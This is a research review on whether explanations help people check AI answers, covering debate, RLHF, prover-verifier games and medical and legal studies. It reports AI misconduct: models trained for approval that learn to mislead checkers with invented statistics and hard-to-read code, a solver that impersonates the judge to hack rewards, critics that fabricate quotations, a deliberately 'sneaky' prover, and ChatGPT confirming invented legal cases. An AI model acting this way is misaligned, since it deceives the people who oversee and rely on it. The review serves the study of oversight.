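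*Confirmation bias* is a stricter test, because its first study instructed 192 people to use several of these methods. They still did worse than the AI alone. Each person had one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them got that question right. In 20 of these 72 conversations, the AI had simply switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the person had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different lines of questioning, or both. So questioning the AI seems to have led people to the right answer in about one in five of the cases where it was initially wrong. The second study's lists of points to look up didn't help, perhaps because they showed where to look but not what was wrong there.

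### Two candidate answers or a list of smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the AI organise the work instead. Their questions covered specialised knowledge, factual research, long texts, puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Like Jain and colleagues in their fact-checking study, they focused on questions where the AI, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence.

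Some people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw a breakdown of the question, in which GPT-5-mini divided it into smaller questions, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80%, and could override its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it divided each question into about nine smaller ones and sent one in five of those to a person.

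The table shows the share of right answers on 122 test questions. The last column is calculated from the published results for each type of question.

| | All questions | AI right | AI wrong | Without the deception questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% | 25% |
| People with two candidate answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% | 33% |
| People with a breakdown | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% | 31% |
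| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Seeing two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006). The 5.3-point increase when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.213). Overall, people who saw two candidates were about as accurate as the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, because people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its answer was wrong. But these people were no less accurate than people working alone. In contrast, Si and colleagues' one-sided explanations made people less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. A second candidate may have limited the harm, although people tended to favour the first even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they were easy to verify, for example when they gave people something specific to look for in a long text.

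#### Where the breakdown failed

Xu and colleagues write that critiques and task breakdowns both improved human accuracy. The breakdowns did so only after software chose, question by question, between the answer people reached with the breakdown and the AI's own. Before that step, people with a breakdown did slightly worse than people working alone.

The results varied greatly by type of question. Breakdowns looked most promising on factual questions that required several separate searches. The majority answer of people with a breakdown was right on 55% of these, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. GPT-5-mini sent people almost half of the smaller questions, so they did a substantial part of the work, but the gain over people alone was only two questions out of 20. The breakdown also raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 38% to 63%. This gain probably had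 little to do with human checking, because the AI answered nearly all of the smaller questions itself and also scored 63% on its own.

On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Many of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once and could not be split into independent parts. In some cases GPT-5-mini's confidence was at least 90% for every part, so it sent none of them to a person and still reached the wrong answer.

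The 17 deception questions asked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The majority answer was correct on 9 of them when people worked alone and on none when people had a breakdown. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and put none of them to the human checker because it was confident about them all.

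## What training for human approval does to human checking

The models in these experiments had learned to write explanations during training. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the chatbot in small steps so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

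This method rewards approval, which wrong answers can also earn. If *p* is again the share of answers that are right, and checkers accept a share *h* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones, then

approval = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*.

Checking accuracy has the same first term, but its second term is (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*). More convincing wrong answers therefore raise approval and lower checking accuracy. A chatbot can gain approval by being right more often or by making its answers more convincing, whether they are right or wrong. When questions are too hard for it to be right more often, it can gain approval only by making its answers more convincing.

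### Checkers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

One task took its reading-comprehension questions from a dataset used in several of the debate experiments. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 checkers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text but had only three minutes per question. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate study. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

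In the other task, programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. In a pilot, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests, about 34 on average.

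RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed what checkers accepted.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | Checkers' error rate | Change in approval | From right answers | From wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 | −5 | +11 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 | +1 | +8 |
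| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 | 0 | +14 |

The last two columns are calculated assuming the share of right answers stayed the same. Checkers make one more error when they accept another wrong answer and one fewer when they accept another right one, so the changes in approval and errors together show which answers gained approval.

After RLHF, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. If checkers had only become more lenient, they would also have accepted more right answers, since they had rejected roughly a third or more of those before. The training seems to have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, they were right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

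The acceptance rates for wrong answers are based on about 100 questions per comparison, all of which the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases are about three times their standard errors. However, the programming result is based on only ten people, and a test comparing each person's error rates before and after was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

#### Why the wrong answers became convincing

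RLHF removed some of the clues that an answer was wrong. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Contradictions like this had helped readers catch ChatGPT's wrong explanations of factual claims. After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

After RLHF, the model also made up more convincing evidence. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about subscriptions. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with invented statistics, presented as quotations. A checker who had the source text but little time to search it wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right.

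In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Checkers found them hard to follow and relied on running tests instead. One program passed every test its checker wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the checkers' mistakes.

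Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but the method did little better than chance. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

For comparison, they repeated the training, rewarding only right answers, and had people check 160 of the questions. The models were right more often, and false acceptances rose much less. But this reward didn't encourage good explanations, and the reading model's arguments were often so unconvincing that checkers said they were unsure.

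### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues describe their method as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

They found that the training software had cut the reading texts to less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened texts, classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. It had little chance to become more accurate, so the way to earn more reward was to be more persuasive.

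They then ran a corrected version of the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. People do often rate long answers without checking them fully, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention that the text was missing, and its own human checkers could at least look things up. The model also had to answer questions about passages it had never seen, which developers would normally try to avoid.

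The re-examination is also limited, because it covered only one of the three training set-ups and included no human checkers. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. Missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although they say it does. A model whose accuracy stays flat could still have become more persuasive, and only human checkers could have shown whether it had.

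The criticism weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training.

The measurements of human checkers are still valid. They show that a model can learn to mislead people when being convincing is much easier than being right, but they are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

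#### The same pattern without missing text

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern in grade-school mathematics, using AI judges that could see the whole problem. When a small model was trained to win one judge's approval, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while its accuracy went from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded right answers instead, the same model's accuracy rose by about five points.

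In one accepted solution, the model correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A person who checked the last sum would have caught the error, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people such training would mislead. Within a family of judges, the larger ones were fooled less often, but even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

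### Training solutions to be checkable

OpenAI researchers tried rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker model could check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, then tested whether people could check them too. The model that writes the solutions is called the prover, and the model that scores them is called the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had only about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round of the game has three steps:

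1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, then begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

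Unlike training for approval, training in the helpful role penalises wrong solutions that are convincing. The sneaky role supplies the verifier with harder examples. If the verifier gives high scores to a confident tone, the sneaky prover will copy it, and in the next round the tone will accompany wrong solutions as often as right ones. The tone's likelihood ratio falls to about 1, so rewarding it no longer helps the verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones. Features that are hard to fake, such as steps that follow from one another, should remain useful.

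Kirchner and colleagues set two conditions for success. The first is that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. The second is that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it. In the terms used here, *h* should be 1 and *f* should be 0. They prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, but real models don't meet the proof's assumptions.

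#### What happened to human checkers

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly 16,000 judgements, split about equally between right and wrong solutions.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also reports on a prover trained only to get the right answer. The prover began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote mostly unintelligible text, though its answers were still right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking such highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

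With the helpful prover, people's accuracy rose over successive rounds and ended about where it had been with the original model's solutions. The game therefore prevented a loss but did not make people better checkers. The prover's own accuracy also improved only about half as much as it did when trained for right answers alone, a shortfall researchers call a legibility tax.

The main human experiment didn't include solutions from the sneaky prover. In an earlier pilot, ten people found its errors harder to catch as the rounds went on. OpenAI's examples show why this might happen. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the sneaky prover correctly got 9 for Shawna's age but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In a later round, it multiplied 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age, then 15 by 5 to get 75 for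 her father's. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a checker has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. Still, the result would make sense, because the verifier received new training after each round of sneaky solutions and the people didn't. A method that makes honest solutions easier to check may also make a model better at deceiving people when asked to.

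A verifier much smaller than the prover made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The experiment covered only grade-school problems with known answers, so it doesn't show whether the method works for law or medicine.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to answer correctly, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that less capable systems can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar approach.

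### Training against a critic

Another approach is to train a model against an opponent that exposes its errors. The main experiments with this approach used AI judges, so they don't directly measure human checking.

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having a model argue against itself about stories, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time. Their judge became more accurate after the debaters had learned to win. Khan and colleagues saw a similar improvement in their AI judges when they selected more persuasive arguments, without further training.

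In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a critic could stop a model from exploiting a weaker judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning reward through flaws in the judging instead of doing the task well.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with no further training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's main reward was the share of votes in favour of its solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers compared this method with training the solver without a critic and with rewarding correct answers directly.

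| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for right answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's reward and training on a reward for right answers, but that was only about two percentage points. The critic mattered more later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak. Without it, accuracy fell as the solver learned to exploit the judge. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training before it fell.

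The solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's responses meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. People would presumably notice an impersonated judge more easily, but they might be less resistant to the solver's authoritative language and unexplained shortcuts.

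#### The critic also exploited the judge

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words controlled this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

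Even with a limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it only for votes against the solver, and it learned to object anyway. A critic like this would give a human checker many false alarms.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solver or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, which involved no training, later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Replies to the critic may become more useful once it has learned to make false claims. Software that checks quotations, as in the story debates, would also have stopped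 the invented quotations.

Other debate training has gone less well. Kenton and colleagues describe a similarly designed experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest the task was too easy for the starting model, which had little left to learn about solving the problems or finding errors.

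### What should training reward?

The table simplifies these methods to show which outcomes earn a reward. Its last row pays only when the checker makes the right decision.

| What earns the reward | Right answer accepted | Right answer rejected | Wrong answer accepted | Wrong answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A right answer that convinces (helpful prover) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
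| Rejection (critic in debate) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A correct verdict by the checker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues tried the reward in the last row with an AI judge. They gave the critic solutions to problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for giving the right verdict itself, it learned to do this accurately. So it could learn to recognise errors but had trouble getting the judge to recognise them, perhaps because the judge's votes were hard to change or noisy.

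Even a reward for correct verdicts could teach an AI to write explanations that simply make checkers more lenient, if most of the training answers were right. In the invented case at the start, such an explanation raised checkers' accuracy when the AI was usually right and lowered it when the AI was right half the time. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would discourage these explanations, although an explanation could still earn some reward by correcting checkers' initial tendency to be too lenient or too strict.

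An explainer might also learn just to state its verdict. If it were usually right, checkers would do well by believing it, and the reward would rise without anyone examining the reasons. Checkers would then not catch its errors. Including a sneaky explainer in the training should reduce this problem, because the sneaky explainer could state false verdicts just as confidently, and checkers would have to rely on whatever was harder to fake.

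None of these experiments rewarded a model according to whether human checkers reached the right verdict. Doing so would be expensive, since even evaluating finished models in Kirchner and colleagues' main test could take up to 200 hours, at 45 seconds per judgement. An AI judge could replace people for most of the training, with regular tests to see whether the benefit carries over to human checkers. Those tests would need to include wrong answers with explanations written to deceive, which Kirchner and colleagues tried only in their flawed pilot.

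## Clinicians, lawyers and everyday users

The same explanation may help one checker and mislead another, so tests with one group may not predict results with another. Most checkers in the experiments so far were paid volunteers or students, judging questions outside their own work. Doctors and lawyers know more about the answers they check and have more to lose from a mistake. Ordinary chatbot users decide for themselves whether to check. The best evidence on trained people comes from medicine.

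### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with and without help from AI. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, wrote the explanations for diagnoses made by another model. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to give reasons for that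 diagnosis, so the explanations were one-sided, much like the rationales in the exam-problem experiment.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to lay people's accuracy, compared with their judgements without AI.

| What the AI provided | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
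| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither change was significant by itself (*p* = 0.18 and 0.11), but the difference between them was (*p* = 0.032). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, credits the explanations with a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 21, but the prediction alone accounts for most of both.

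According to the crossing-point formula, these explanations beat the prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. With this AI, people scored about 3 points higher with the explanations, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). If following a wrong AI answer does three times as much harm as not following a right one, the crossing point rises to about 80%, just below the AI's actual accuracy. People averaged 75.8% across all kinds of AI help, up from 69.7% without AI, but they would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

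Almost all of that improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a point, which is not a detectable change. So the AI mainly stopped people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer, and there is no sign that it helped them avoid the more serious mistake of missing a cancer.

One of the misleading explanations shows why lay people had trouble. The AI had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Participants had just read a tutorial that listed asymmetry as a warning sign, and they could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven. But they couldn't judge how much unevenness matters, whereas anyone can see that a line through a maze wall is wrong. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited ones that were only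 partly present or hard to make out.

Lay people also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly still raised lay people's accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did.

### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

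The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing among conditions such as Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Their AI was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and about 33% with it. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but with so few physicians in each group this difference wasn't significant (*p* above 0.2). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw.

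Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports the lead author's suggestion that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI's reasons against it, whereas a lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the exam-problem experiment, in which people who couldn't solve a problem got little from a one-sided explanation of it.

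However, the accuracy figures can't show whether the physicians resisted the AI's wrong suggestions. If a doctor is right about only one photograph in nine, their accuracy can't fall much further. For example, if the doctor first thinks of psoriasis, the AI suggests Lyme disease and both are wrong, the doctor's answer is wrong whether or not they switch to the AI's.

The physicians also did not follow a lot of good advice. Even if all their correct diagnoses with AI came from cases where the AI was right, they ranked its answer first in only about two in five of those cases. They included it among their three diagnoses more often, in up to three quarters of those cases. Some of what looks like resistance to wrong advice may be reluctance to follow any advice.

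To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if that person was never right when the AI was wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (*p* = 0.037). But the measure partly reflects knowledge, so physicians could appear less deferential just by knowing a few more diseases. Each person saw only two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong, so someone with the physicians' unaided accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential about three times in four.

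The same problem affects a result that Columbia DBMI presents as a vulnerability among physicians. Among those who read written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came before their own than when it came after. The study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so this difference amounts to about four people. The order did not detectably affect the physicians' final accuracy (*p* = 0.57).

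With written explanations, the physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could help even if accuracy doesn't improve, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

#### Specialists who can do the task unaided

Wrong advice can lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

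Experience clearly helped, but even the experts misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category. The study's design encouraged trust, because the first ten suggestions were always right. The AI suggested a category without explaining it, so the result shows the effect of seeing an AI's answer, not an explanation.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how well 76 dermatologists identified melanomas with a plain AI prediction and with an explained one. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless cases, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is small, and an average over all cases doesn't show how the dermatologists did when the AI was wrong.

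### Medical students choosing medicines

An experiment with 257 Chinese medical students separates those cases. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each student 15 short case histories from a bank of exam questions and asked which of five medicines to prescribe. One patient was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Putting more points on the right medicine earned them more and increased a donation to patients.

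GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the whole question bank correctly, compared with 61.7% for the students in a preliminary test. Half the students saw only its recommendation. The others also saw its reasoning, which in the heart patient's case covered his blood results and gave reasons for putting a statin ahead of a drug aimed at triglycerides. Accuracy here means the average share of points that students gave the right medicine after seeing the advice.

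| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, the explanations raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points, to about 71%, slightly below the AI's own accuracy. The gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong would cancel out if the AI were right about 44% of the time, or 70% if losses count three times as much as gains. Explanations therefore helped on balance in this experiment, although Khanna and colleagues call their result a "transparency paradox". The participants, whom they call physicians, were all students in their fourth to sixth year.

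Here too, the recommendation did most of the harm. Students who had favoured the right medicine before the AI recommended a wrong one put an average of only 35.7% of their points on the right medicine afterwards, even with no explanation. The explanation reduced this to 21.3%, a loss of 14.4 percentage points. When students had been wrong and the AI was right, the explanation added 13.9 percentage points.

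These two changes are almost the same size, so the explanations seem to have made students more willing to give up their own answer whether or not they should have. Treating the average shares as acceptance rates gives a *d′* of about 0.3 without explanations and 0.4 with them. Jones and colleagues found a much larger benefit when students could argue with GPT-4.5 about answers they were confident of, whereas the medical students could only read the explanations.

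Khanna and colleagues looked separately at students who were competent but appropriately unsure of themselves. Explanations raised these students' accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, which works out to a small net loss with an AI of this accuracy. These students often had a right answer to abandon, so they had the most to lose. The physicians in the skin study seldom had one, which helps reconcile this result with the finding that physicians were harder to mislead than lay people.

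#### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Khanna and colleagues also varied how the AI stated its advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw its two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse.

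The underlying figures suggest otherwise. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students were 18.2% accurate with probabilities and 10.4% accurate with a single recommendation. With an explanation, they were 11.6% and 7.3% accurate. Explanations therefore reduced accuracy more for students who saw probabilities, but those students started higher and remained more accurate. The difference between the two drops is also only about as large as its standard error. When the AI was right, students were three or four points less accurate with probabilities, as would be expected if probabilities made them more cautious in general.

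The paper also estimates that always showing explanations would be worth $1.8 billion a year worldwide, and that showing them selectively, for example only when the AI is very confident or only to less competent doctors, would be worth $2.4 to $2.6 billion. These figures assume that there are 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year, that each error costs $11,000, and that practising doctors would respond as these students did to exam questions. The experiment did not test selective explanations. When Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence, it didn't make people more accurate.

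### What users do in real conversations

Participants in all these studies were asked to judge an answer. Ordinary users can ask for evidence, dispute the answer, or just carry on. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for these reactions in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from about 98,000 conversations. Users had publicly shared some of the conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to be recorded.

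In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it. Only 1.33% of these answers included a web address, and 1.46% included any link or source a reader could inspect. Appeals to research, experts or some other authority appeared in 31.9%. The 31.9% is probably too high, because a manual check of a small sample confirmed only about two thirds of the phrases the software had flagged. With a correction for this, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

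The recorded share of answers with sources may be lower than the true share. Perplexity, a search engine, normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in this collection included a web address. Of its answers that seemed to cite something, 40% had no source left in the record, so some users must have seen links that the records didn't preserve. Also, many requests, such as help with writing, don't need a source.

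Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers and carried on without doing so after the rest. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking, such as asking "Are you sure?" or requesting a source, from challenging, such as disputing the answer or proposing a different one. A language model assigned these labels. One person reviewed 200 examples of each and agreed with 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges, but nobody measured how many the model missed.

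Users questioned 28.7% of answers on average, but some did so far more often. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were most common when people wanted technical help, perhaps because users can see that something is wrong when a program fails to run. They were least common in writing tasks.

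Users tended to check and challenge answers with links more than answers without them. Links may prompt people to think critically, but people who have already asked for a source are also more likely to get a link and to keep asking questions. Reasoning traces had no consistent association with either checking or challenging. When an answer had a visible trace, users in the publicly shared conversations were more likely to challenge it than to ask for evidence, while users in WildChat were more likely to ask for evidence.

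The main limitation of such records is that nobody knows which answers were right. Whether users were careless to carry on after 71% of answers depends on how many of those answers were correct. Records also leave out whatever happens outside the chat. A user who looks up an answer elsewhere, finds it correct and moves on counts as having accepted it without question. Someone who reads an answer and leaves, which is probably common, doesn't appear in the data because the analysis requires a reply.

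#### How often people open sources

The records don't include clicks either, so data on how often people open sources has to come from experiments. In the experiments described earlier, nearly everyone looked at evidence that opened in the same window, but people followed links for only about a quarter of answers and hovered over citations for about a tenth.

The lowest of these rates, from Ding and colleagues, is probably the closest to everyday behaviour, since participants asked a chatbot their own questions and nobody paid them to find errors. They still knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. If rates are this low in daily life, most readers get the extra trust that citations produce in laboratory experiments without the protection of reading the source.

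### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT to check itself

In the best-known failure of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who signed the brief had relied on research by his colleague, who had used ChatGPT to find the cases, asked it whether they were real, and accepted its answer that they were.

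Biswas and Lin's scheme would count that question as checking, so the 28.7% of answers that users questioned must include some checks that were no better. Asking a model to confirm its own answer is informative only if it is much more likely to confirm right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a lawyer is 80% sure a case exists, and a chatbot confirms every real case and 90% of invented ones. The chatbot's confirmation should raise the lawyer's confidence only to about 82%. If the lawyer instead searches a legal database that contains 99% of real cases and no invented ones, and finds nothing, confidence should fall from 80% to about 4%.

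Further questions to the same system sometimes expose an error, as they did for some of Bowman and colleagues' participants. But a person who gets a reassuring reply can't easily tell whether the model has found support for its answer or is repeating the mistake. The lawyer who questioned the system further seems to have treated its reply as a second opinion.

The case counts against the idea that training and high stakes are enough to protect people. Lawyers know how to look up a decision, the search takes minutes, and the penalty for citing a fictitious one is severe. If people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, as Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, the lawyer who used ChatGPT should have confirmed the cases elsewhere. Their account fits his behaviour only if he thought it almost impossible that ChatGPT would invent a case and then confirm that it was real.

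One case can't show how often this happens. Lawyers who look up an invented citation and delete it leave no court record, so the public hears only about the checks that failed. The case also can't show whether ChatGPT's assurances made a difference, since the two lawyers might have filed the same brief if it had only listed the citations.
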